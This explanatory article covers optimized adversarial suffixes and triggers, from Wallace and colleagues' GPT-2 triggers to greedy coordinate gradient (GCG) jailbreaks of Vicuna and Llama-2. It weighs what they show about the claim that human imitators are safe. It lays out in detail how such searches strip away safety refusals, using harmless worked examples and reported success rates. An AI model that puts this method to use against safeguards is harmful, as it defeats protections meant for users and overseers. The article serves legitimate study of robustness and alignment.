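# Optimized gibberish suffixes and what they show about language models as human imitators

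## Language models as imitators of human writing

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text, usually unreadable, that changes a language model's answer when added to the end of a request. A search program finds these strings by repeatedly making small changes and keeping those that push the model toward a chosen answer. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that such a suffix could make several commercial chat assistants answer requests they normally refuse.

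Optimized gibberish suffixes are a security problem, and most of the research treats them as one, but they also bear on what language models are. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and some researchers have argued that a good enough imitator of people would be safe because it would stay within the range of what people do. A model that follows a string no person would write or follow looks like a counterexample. Whether it is one depends on exactly what the argument claims and which kind of model the string works on.

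### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

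The standard measure of how badly a model predicted a token in training is the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if a text continues "She put the kettle on the" with "stove", a model that gave "stove" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.05 the loss would be 3.0, and at one in 100,000 it would be 11.5. Because confident wrong predictions incur large losses, a model keeps its average loss low over a large collection of text by giving each continuation about the probability with which it occurs.

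Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity, while a random string of tokens can have one in the thousands or far higher.

The model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine all these probabilities. A gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. For each passage, training computes the gradient and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient for the input instead. This gradient indicates which token swaps are likely to make a chosen answer more probable. Greedy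 coordinate gradient (GCG), the search method that Zou and colleagues introduced, relies on it.

### Pretrained and aligned models

Developers build a chat assistant in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large text collection. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process unusually fully for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, about 14% from academic PDFs, about 7% from computer code and only 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and filtered them down to 38.8 billion by removing pages such as those with too many symbols, too few letters, repeated text or text not in English. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The model therefore learns from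 what people put on the internet, minus much of what looks like noise. Some noise surely remains, since most of these filters keep or drop whole documents and an odd string can sit inside an otherwise normal page.

A pretrained model, or base model, continues text. Given a question, it may answer it, add another question as on a quiz sheet, or write a forum user's complaint that the question was asked recently. It can pass for a simple assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of an assistant being helpful. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a 2021 prompt that did this with fourteen sample conversations. The model is still predicting text, and the prompt has only changed which text is probable.

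Post-training then changes the parameters again, so that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The result is called an aligned model. Post-training usually combines three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The stages differ between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained versions, lists them for several open models. OLMo 2 7B went through the three methods in the order above. Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before preference optimization, and a separate alignment stage at the end.

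Post-training also takes less time than training the base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues report that training the base model took about 47 days and everything after it took about 9.

### The argument that imitation is safe

The computer scientist Michael Cohen described a way to imitate humans in a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?* Operators put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and files, and record what they type. A learning algorithm then infers the group's policy, meaning the probability of each keystroke given everything that came before. Once the inferred policy is good enough, the operators freeze it and run many copies, much faster than a person thinks. Cohen asked whether enough such imitators could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, and thought the scheme "pretty safe". Commenters worried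 that the imitation would deviate from the original, and that even a faithful copy might be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances, because people themselves may be.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator of people would very probably not take control of humanity and then let everyone die. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, but training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people. The paper reasons similarly about a model that continues a story in which a machine takes over the world. The human author whom the model imitates does not know a plan that would work in reality, so the continuation will not contain one.

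The claim concerns only extinction, so one bad answer from a chat assistant does not refute it. Cohen and Hutter also exclude reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term, because their training selects for competence rather than resemblance to people. They regard those agents as a serious danger.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats imitation mathematically and shows what a guarantee would require. Its imitator keeps many candidate models of the person it imitates, the demonstrator, and updates their weights as it observes more behaviour. At each step, it takes the few candidates that best explain the behaviour so far and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator defers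 to the demonstrator, who then chooses the action. For example, if one candidate gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the imitator picks tea with probability 0.2, picks coffee with probability 0.1, and defers with probability 0.7.

If the true demonstrator is among the candidate models, an event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator also has a bounded probability under the imitator. Requests for help also become rare. In a toy simulation of a travel agency with about half a million candidate models, the imitator needed help on average 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit across 20 runs. However, the demonstrator must remain available. Cohen's 2019 proposal froze the policy at some point, and developers of language models normally do the same before release. The 2021 paper warns that deployment with a frozen policy "could lose all resemblance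 to the training phase".

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes systems whose abilities and failures would both be human-like. Such a system would play chess well because it thinks about the game as people do. Many people hope that imitating human writing will give language models these properties without further work. Conjecture does not attribute them to existing language models. It contrasts its approach with large models whose internal workings nobody understands, and wants developers to build from simpler, understandable parts.

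Others doubt that it will. David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that an imitator may learn a planning process unlike a human's. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human.

### Ability, content and response

"Staying within the human range" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

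It can be a bound on ability, meaning that an imitator can do no more than the people it imitates. If the bound holds, a model that has learned only from the games of weekend chess players will not beat grandmasters. The point about the takeover story is a claim of this sort about the quality of a single piece of work, since Cohen's 2019 proposal explicitly relies on imitators outperforming people by being faster and more numerous.

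The claim that a language model imitates human writers can be read as a limit on content, meaning that the model writes only what some person could have written. If asked for a soup recipe, such a model might produce a dull one, or one with far too much salt, but it would not produce three pages of syllables from no known language. Since a person can type anything, "could have written" has to mean something like "might write with non-negligible probability".

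Imitation can also be a bound on responses, meaning that an imitator answers each input as some person would. Suppose a model receives the message "What is the capital of France? plum gravel ninety ninety hinge", where the last five words are invented nonsense. A person would say Paris or ask what the rest was about. If the model replied with a good pancake recipe, the reply would be within human ability, since thousands of people have written pancake recipes, but nobody would send it in answer to that message.

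The bound on response is the strongest of these claims. If an imitator gives only answers that a person would give to the same input, it cannot outdo the best of those people on any task that consists of giving answers. The converse does not hold, because an imitator can stay within human ability and still give an answer that no person would give to that input, as the pancakes show. Safety arguments also need some form of the bound on response, because even a message that people write every day, such as "Approved, go ahead", can do harm depending on what it answers.

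### Why a junk string looks like a test

An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of an otherwise unchanged request to alter the model's answer. Researchers often use "trigger" for such a string in any position. For a harmless example, suppose a developer trains a model to decline all questions about the weather. The model declines when a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow, but gives a forecast when the user repeats the question with gibberish at the end. The suffix is universal if it works on many requests, such as questions about wind, snow and fog. It transfers if a search program found it using one model and it also works on another.

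A human clerk ordered not to discuss the weather might give in to flattery or to a story about a ruined wedding, and a model that gave in to the same things would be failing as a human might. A string of gibberish would give the clerk no reason to disobey. Marks and colleagues, who hold that chat assistants behave largely like human-like characters, list such strings among the observations that appear to be in tension with their view, though they attribute the effect to bugs in the model that plays the character.

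The mathematics of training gives some reason to expect trouble at this spot. The average loss is a weighted sum over contexts,

average loss = Σ P(x) · L(x),

where P(x) is how often the context x occurs in the training text and L(x) is the model's average loss on the token that follows it. For a context that does occur, L(x) is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A context that never occurs has P(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model does with it. Even a perfect result on the training text would leave the response to such a context open.

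This cannot be the whole explanation, because almost every long sentence is new and models continue new sentences well. The parameters that handle familiar text also handle text that resembles it. But a suffix resembles little in the training text, and a program has picked it out of an enormous number of candidates for its effect. The imitator in the 2021 paper can query the demonstrator when its candidate models make different predictions about an unfamiliar situation. An ordinary language model has no such step and returns probabilities for the next token regardless.

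### Refusal comes from later training

Much of the work on suffixes concerns aligned models, where a suffix succeeds if the model stops refusing. Web text contains many refusals, but models learn to refuse harmful requests consistently in post-training. Zou and colleagues describe current alignment methods as after-the-fact repairs to models that can already produce the unwanted text.

When a suffix removes a refusal, there is therefore more than one possible explanation. The suffix may have pushed the model into a response unlike anything in human writing. Or it may have disabled only what post-training added, so that the model continues much as the pretrained model would have, and on the web an answer often follows a question. In the weather example, the pretrained model had no rule against forecasts. If the suffix only switches off the rule that post-training added, the model writes the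 forecast that a predictor of human text would have written anyway, and the weakness is in the post-training.

The two phases are also hard to separate in a finished product, where a strange answer could come from either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models of the time as reinforcement-learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. Such an agent retains much from its start as an imitator, but its training objective is no longer imitation, and Cohen and Hutter's argument does not straightforwardly cover it.

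Strings that a search program finds on a pretrained model give more direct evidence, because post-training has not yet added any refusals for the strings to remove. But a recent "pretrained" model has already trained on a good deal besides ordinary human writing. After their main run, for example, the Olmo 3 base models train on another 100 billion tokens, into which the developers mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare for post-training. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had no such stage.

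## GPT-2 and the nonsense phrases of 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The text came from 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had no post-training. OpenAI described it as "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it continues.

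In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short phrases that would make several kinds of language model fail on any input. For the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, they found a six-token phrase, mostly broken words, that led the model to write racist text. The phrase goes before the user's text, not after it like a suffix.

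### The objective

The search scores each trigger phrase. In its general form, the score is a loss averaged over two collections, the target texts that the attacker wants and the texts that users might type. For each pair, the loss adds up one term per token of the target, based on that token's probability given the trigger, the user's text and the earlier part of the target. A trigger with a low average loss makes the targets likely whatever the user has typed.

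For a harmless example, suppose the targets are thirty complaints about cold soup, and the user texts include a line of poetry and a question about trains. A trigger scores well if GPT-2 assigns the soup complaints high probability both when the trigger is combined with the poetry and when it is combined with the question. Wallace and colleagues aimed for output similar in content to the targets. They did not expect the model to reproduce any particular target, because a good language model continues the user's text grammatically, and no single sentence could follow every input.

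They first used racist tweets as targets and other tweets as user texts. They then found that thirty racist statements of their own, averaging about ten tokens, gave similar results even when they left the user's text out of the calculation. This made the search much simpler, but it no longer optimized for a phrase that worked with any input, so that had to be checked afterwards.

The paper prints the loss term for each token as log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, while ordinary training uses −log p. Both fall as p rises, so minimizing either one makes the target tokens more likely, but they weight the tokens differently. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers −log p by 0.69 but lowers log(1 − p) by only 0.01.

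### Estimating the effect of a swap

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10²⁸ possible six-token phrases. Even if the program changes only one token at a time, it has about 300,000 swaps to choose from at each step, and to measure them all it would have to run the model on the targets for each swap.

The gradient offers a shortcut. A program cannot change a token by a small amount, since there is nothing halfway between "soup" and "train". However, the model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2), and the loss varies smoothly with those numbers. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ that of a possible replacement, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to e, then

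L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇L.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as having a constant slope from e to e′.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the loss is L(x, y) = (x − 1)² + (y − 3)². The current token's embedding is e = (2, 1), where the loss is 5 and the gradient is (2, −4). Three candidates compare as follows.

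| Candidate | Embedding e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | −4 | −3 |
| fog | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | +2 | +3 |
| tin | (1, 6) | (−1, 5) | −22 | +4 |

For "lamp", the estimate is 0 × 2 + 1 × (−4) = −4, close to the true change. The estimate for "fog" is also about right. But "tin" is far from the current token, and the slope turns upwards long before that point. The estimate therefore ranks "tin" first, although it is the worst of the three, and predicts a loss of −17, which this function can never reach.

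The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to attack text classifiers by changing single characters. One run of the model to compute the loss and one backward calculation to get the gradient are enough to estimate the effect of every possible change. When the target was a classifier that sorted news articles into four subjects, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the articles it tried, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. The changes had little effect on people, whose median accuracy on the same task fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

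Researchers still use the estimate. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for prompts that reveal what parts of a language model respond to, states the underlying assumption that the gradient predicts what happens when one token replaces another outright. *GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes the errors of such methods to the problem with "tin", which is that a Taylor approximation is most accurate close to its starting point and many tokens are not close to it.

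For this reason, Wallace and colleagues used the estimate only to shortlist tokens. For GPT-2, the program started with the token "a" repeated six times. At each position, from left to right, it took the 100 tokens with the best estimates, measured the actual loss for each and kept the best. One pass therefore needed about 600 measurements instead of 300,000. After a swap, the program turned the phrase back into text and split it into tokens again, because GPT-2 might divide the same letters differently. Greedy coordinate gradient, published in 2023, uses the same estimate in a different loop.

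On some tasks, random search works almost as well as gradient search. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the method on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Putting a three-word trigger from the gradient search in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from about 91% to 8.6%. A trigger found by drawing words at random and keeping those with the best measured loss cut it to 11.3%. But both triggers consisted of plainly negative words, which are easy to find by chance. When Wallace and colleagues banned words that express a sentiment, their own three-word trigger still cut a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

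### What GPT-2 wrote

Wallace and colleagues generated 100 samples from the 117M model, choosing each token from the ten most probable, and labelled them by hand. They found that 63% contained an explicitly racist statement, and that 98% were about race, offensive or both. They acknowledge that such judgements are highly subjective. Their detailed breakdown mistakenly adds up to 110%: 63% racist, 20% about race but not explicitly racist, 25% offensive in some other way and 2% none of these. If the 25% is a misprint for 15%, the total is 100% and the first three categories add up to the reported 98%.

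The phrase also worked on the 345M version of GPT-2 without any further search. Of 100 samples, 58% were racist, 18% were about race without being explicitly racist, 21% were offensive in some other way and 3% were none of these. The larger model wrote more fluently. The same developer trained both versions on the same kind of web text, so this is a fairly easy case of transfer. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) later reported that the phrase also led Meta's OPT-350M to write racist text, but gave no rate.

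All the labelled samples were generated from the trigger alone, with no user text. The paper supports its claim that the phrase works whatever the user types with two outputs from the 117M model, both with short user inputs, and invites readers to try their own in an online demo. This is weak evidence for universality. But on the classification tasks, the researchers measured the effect of their triggers over whole test sets.

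### The topical word and the fragments around it

The phrase includes the name of a racial group. To test whether this word alone caused the racist output, Wallace and colleagues gave it to GPT-2 without the rest of the phrase, and only 2% of 100 samples contained explicit racism. When they replaced it with the name of another group in the full phrase, the model still produced racist text. The other fragments therefore contribute a great deal to the effect, even though they mean almost nothing to a reader.

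Subhash and colleagues ran further tests on the phrase, apparently using OPT-350M rather than GPT-2. Deleting words from the left made racist output less frequent. Of the 24 possible orders of its four words, only 6 led to coherent racist text, and in 5 of those the group's name came last. They also replaced the last word with each of 100 random English words, and 5 of these led to problematic output. The samples were small, with ten sentences for each deletion, and the tests covered only one phrase. Still, the results suggest that the topical word supplies a subject and the fragments before it make the model more likely to write about it in a hostile way.

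Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, repeated the search on the 117M model with four other topics. For each topic, they wrote one set of target sentences in favour of a position, one against it and one mixed. They found 50 triggers for each set and generated 20 samples per trigger. For vaccine safety and climate change, 73% to 88% of the samples were on topic on average, depending on the set. For the shape of the Earth, the average was only 6% to 19%, although the best single trigger reached 75%. The flat-Earth triggers also mixed recognizable words with scraps such as "fff".

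The triggers controlled the opinion less than the topic. Those for climate change tended to produce text saying that humans cause it, and those for vaccines tended to produce text against vaccination, even when the target sentences argued the opposite. Triggers for more obscure topics controlled the opinion somewhat better, but far fewer of their samples were on topic. If a trigger could make GPT-2 write anything, the opinions should have matched those in the target sentences. It seems more likely that the trigger selected a topic and the model filled in what its training text usually said about it. Heidenreich and Williams did not check the training text for this, so the explanation remains a guess.

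### Ordinary web text after an unnatural prompt

There is better evidence that GPT-2 learned its racist text from people. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran an automatic toxicity detector over the model's training data, and 4.3% of the documents scored as toxic. At least 63,000 of the documents had been linked in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. The detector tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, so the 4.3% is only a rough figure.

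GPT-2 also wrote toxic text without any trigger. Gehman and colleagues gave it the first halves of sentences from the web and generated 25 continuations of each. When the opening was not itself toxic, at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic 48% of the time. If every opening carried the same risk, about 2.6% of individual continuations would be toxic. This figure is not directly comparable to the 63% for the trigger, because a program scored the continuations, and it scored them for toxicity rather than explicit racism. But the trigger seems to have made GPT-2 frequently write a kind of text that it already wrote occasionally.

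A similar explanation fits another result from 2019. Adding a single word cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on examples where it had to recognize that one sentence follows from another. The most effective words were mostly ones associated with a different answer in the training data. GPT-2's phrase may exploit learned associations of the same kind, but Wallace and colleagues did not trace it to any pattern in the web text.

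The experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt the bound on content. People write racist rants, GPT-2's training data included some of them, and the samples resemble them. The samples also show no ability beyond that of a human writer.

The bound on response is harder to judge. Heidenreich and Williams expect a person who received such a phrase to be confused or ignore it, and they suggest sending triggers to suspicious social media accounts to test whether a language model runs them. By that standard, GPT-2 fails to respond as a person would. But GPT-2 was trained to continue documents, not to answer messages. A fairer comparison is with someone who sees the phrase at the top of a web page and has to guess what comes next. That person might notice the name of a racial group among garbled words and guess that an abusive comment follows.

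The word-order tests count against this reading, at least for OPT-350M, which is also a purely pretrained model. Someone guessing from the topic and the garbled typing would probably make much the same guess after the words were reordered, yet 18 of the 24 orders did not lead to coherent racist text. OPT-350M was apparently sensitive to details of the phrase that would give a human reader no information. The same may be true of GPT-2, but how far it departed from human guesses is unknown, because Wallace and colleagues did not ask people to continue the phrase. The case is also less clear because both the phrase and the target sentences concern race. Later studies of pretrained models avoid some of this difficulty by searching for gibberish that leads to ordinary sentences.

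## Greedy coordinate gradient, the search method published in 2023

Unlike GPT-2, the chat assistants of 2023 refused some requests, so a trigger could now be used to remove refusals. People mostly got around these refusals with prompts they wrote by hand, such as by claiming to be researchers who needed examples of harmful text. Automatic searches did much worse until greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which was built almost entirely from existing techniques.

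### Why text looked hard to attack

For about ten years, researchers had been able to make image classifiers give almost any chosen answer by slightly changing the picture. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can compute the gradient and adjust every pixel slightly to make the chosen answer more likely. Text can't be adjusted this way because a token can only be swapped for another token. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) also point out that an attack on a classifier only counts if the right answer stays the same. This is hard to guarantee with text, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

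Unreadable text therefore proved little about a classifier, and Zou and colleagues suspect this is one reason earlier attacks on language models were less successful. This problem doesn't arise with a chat assistant, because the model should not carry out a harmful request, whatever words are added to it.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, on chat models. Each search could choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message to try to make the model write a toxic phrase in an otherwise harmless conversation. The chat format made this harder because, after the user's message, the software adds a marker that the user cannot change to start the assistant's turn. When the chosen tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, 61% on a LLaMA chat model without safety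 training, and 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with further training against harmful answers. GBDA succeeded in 16%, 10% and 1%.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether the searches had failed on Vicuna because the model was robust or because the searches were weak. They built test problems known to have solutions. After the word "Barack", for example, a model almost always writes "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", the model will probably close the bracket instead. They tried up to a million strings in front of passages from Wikipedia and found cases where some string made GPT-2 produce a rare next token. They then ran each search on these problems and accepted any string with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, the searches solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Their failure on Vicuna was therefore little evidence that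 no working string existed.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked four models that accept both pictures and text. They got the chosen toxic text every time by adjusting the pixels. They conjectured that a better search over text would do the same to aligned models without a picture, and GCG soon confirmed this.

### Aiming at the opening of the answer

GCG needs a number that it can try to lower. Zou and colleagues use the negative log probability of a chosen opening for the model's answer. If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and t₁ … t_H are the tokens of the opening, the loss is

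L(x) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

The search can change only the suffix tokens in x. The opening agrees to the request and repeats it. For the model that declines all questions about the weather, the opening could be "Sure, here is tomorrow's forecast:".

A complete answer would be a worse target than an opening that repeats the request. A willing model could answer in thousands of ways, and the attacker's version might be improbable among them. It would also fit only one question, while the attacker wants a suffix that works with many. The single word "Sure" is too short a target, because a suffix that meant "never mind, tell me a joke" would make "Sure" very likely, and the model would then tell a joke. Repeating the request in the opening keeps the answer on the subject.

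Once the model has written the opening, it usually goes on to give the forecast, because its own words are now part of the text it continues. Carlini and colleagues, who also targeted the first words of the answer, saw the same thing, though in one case Vicuna wrote the abusive phrase and then added that it was kidding. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) later proposed that this happens because safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that reaches further, suppressing unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and the 100th token.

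For the comparison with human writers, this means the search has to cause only one strange event, the model agreeing after it reads gibberish.

### One step of the search

Zou and colleagues use a suffix of 20 tokens, which can start as something arbitrary such as a row of exclamation marks. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. Changing a single token gives 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps. At each step the program does the following:

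1. It computes the gradient of the loss at all 20 positions. Through the same first-order estimate that Wallace and colleagues used on GPT-2, this gives a predicted effect for every one of the 640,000 swaps.
2. For each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the best predictions, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. It draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each of the resulting strings and measures the actual loss.
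4. It keeps the string with the lowest measured loss and starts the next step from there.

The method is called "greedy" because each step takes the best swap available, regardless of later steps, and "coordinate" because each swap changes one position. The published algorithm compares the 512 new strings only with one another, so if all of them are worse than the current string, it still moves to the best of them and the loss rises.

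A run takes 500 steps, so it evaluates 256,000 strings. That is fewer than the number of single swaps available at the first step, and a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁰ possible strings.

Suppose the weather model currently gives the opening "Sure, here is tomorrow's forecast:" a probability of 0.02, so the loss is −log 0.02 = 3.91. Most of this loss may come from the first word. For example, if "Sure" has a probability of 0.025 and the rest of the opening has a probability of 0.8 once "Sure" is there, the product is 0.02. Here is how two of the swaps the program tests compare.

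| Swap | Predicted change in loss | Measured change | New loss | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.2 | 3.71 | 0.024 |
| B | −0.9 | −1.1 | 2.81 | 0.060 |

GCG chooses B, which triples the probability of the opening, whereas a program that relied on the gradient alone would choose A and gain almost nothing. The model will still refuse most of the time, so GCG continues searching from the new string, for which it must recompute all the predictions.

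As in the search on GPT-2, GCG uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test. *ADAPT* measured how well the gradient predicts which swaps help, using a harmless task: finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Along saved GCG runs for 50 features, the researchers sampled swaps from the 1,024 with the best predictions and checked which ones helped. Within this group, a better rank hardly made a swap more likely to help, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. When the researchers sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, better-ranked swaps were more likely to help. The gradient also tended to undervalue punctuation and formatting tokens.

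Because the gradient's predictions are inaccurate, the search has to test many candidates. HotFlip, the 2017 method, took the token with the best prediction and tested no alternatives. *GlitchMiner* points out that AutoPrompt and GCG compensate for the inaccuracy by testing large batches.

GCG's results also depend on luck. In the *ADAPT* experiments, runs that started from the same text often reached very different activations, and the typical gap between the best and the worst was 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. Since each step keeps only one string, an early choice can lead to a string that no single swap improves much, even if much better strings exist. A failed run therefore does not show that a model is safe from such strings.

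### The small change from AutoPrompt

The closest relative of GCG is AutoPrompt, which Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used to study what pretrained models know rather than to attack them. They worked with models that learn to fill in blanks in a text. To test whether such a model could tell good film reviews from bad ones, they added a few words and a blank after each review and checked which words the model gave a high probability in the blank. With the handwritten phrase "this movie was" before the blank, the model RoBERTa classified 85.2% of test reviews correctly. With "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", a string that the search found and no person would have suggested, it classified 91.4% correctly.

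AutoPrompt also shortlists tokens by gradient and then measures their real effect. But it tests swaps at only one position, chosen in advance, while GCG spreads its tests over all positions. In the example above, AutoPrompt might have run all 512 tests at the position of swap A. Zou and colleagues found this small difference surprisingly important, given that both methods ran the model the same number of times.

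They also compared GCG with two methods that don't swap tokens during the search. GBDA, from Guo and colleagues, gives each position a set of probabilities, such as 70% "soup" and 30% "train", and feeds the model the matching mixture of embeddings. Because the probabilities can change gradually, ordinary gradient methods work on them. At the end, the program draws real tokens according to the probabilities. Guo and colleagues note that these tokens may fail even if the mixture worked, so the program draws several times. GBDA had earlier cut a news classifier's accuracy from about 95% to 2.5%.

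*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, a method that keeps a freely adjustable list of numbers for each position. At every step, PEZ finds the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest to these numbers, computes the gradient at those embeddings, and uses it to adjust the numbers. Wen and colleagues used PEZ mainly to find short prompts that make an image generator reproduce the content or style of a picture.

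### Several requests at once

To find a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses. If r₁ … r_m are the requests, s is the suffix and Lⱼ is the loss for the opening that matches request rⱼ, the program tries to minimize

L₁(r₁ + s) + L₂(r₂ + s) + … + L_m(r_m + s),

where "+" inside the brackets means putting the suffix after the request. Suppose that the weather model gets one question about wind and one about snow, with losses of 3.0 and 2.0. A swap that lowers the wind loss to 1.0 but raises the snow loss to 4.5 increases the sum from 5.0 to 5.5. A swap that lowers both by 0.4 reduces it to 4.2, so the program prefers it. In this way the search passes over tokens that help only with the wording of one question.

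The program also adds up the gradients to make its shortlists, after limiting the length of each one so that a request with a very steep slope cannot dominate the choice of candidates. It starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix succeeds on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues got better results this way than by starting with the full set. They also took the same sum over several models to find suffixes that transfer.

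### AdvBench

Zou and colleagues tested the search on AdvBench, a two-part benchmark they created. The first part has 500 harmful strings, such as threats and false claims, which range from 3 to 44 tokens and average 16. The search succeeds if the model outputs the exact string. The second part has 500 harmful requests, and the search succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the request. Deciding whether it has done so sometimes takes human judgement. Producing an exact string is harder because a single wrong token counts as failure.

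People wrote only a small part of this material. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 requests, then had a language model without safety training produce more in the same style, showing it five examples at a time. The set has since grown to 574 strings and 520 requests, according to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of such attacks. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a later benchmark of 100 harmful requests, took only 18% of them from AdvBench. Its developers made sure that the requests were all different and that a model could fulfil each one by writing text, which they say several earlier collections did not ensure.

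### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

The direct tests used two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both are small and long out of date, so the scores don't show how well such suffixes work on current systems.

Zou and colleagues ran three kinds of tests. In the exact-string test, the 20 optimized tokens were the user's entire message, and the program ran a new search for each of 100 strings. In the single-request test, it searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests. In the last test, it searched for one suffix using 25 requests, and the researchers then tried that suffix on 100 other requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

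| Model | Method | Exact strings | Single requests | The 25 requests used in the search | 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

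(For exact strings on Llama-2, the text of the paper gives 55% in one place and 57% in another.)

On Vicuna's held-out requests, AutoPrompt and GCG both succeeded 98% of the time. Vicuna's refusals were evidently so easy to remove that a method from 2020 could do it, and the searches that Carlini and colleagues had tried were indeed too weak. The gap between the two methods was much larger on Llama-2, where GCG reached 84% and AutoPrompt 35%. Llama-2 is also the more informative model, since *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* names it as one of two open families whose safety training came closest to that of leading commercial systems.

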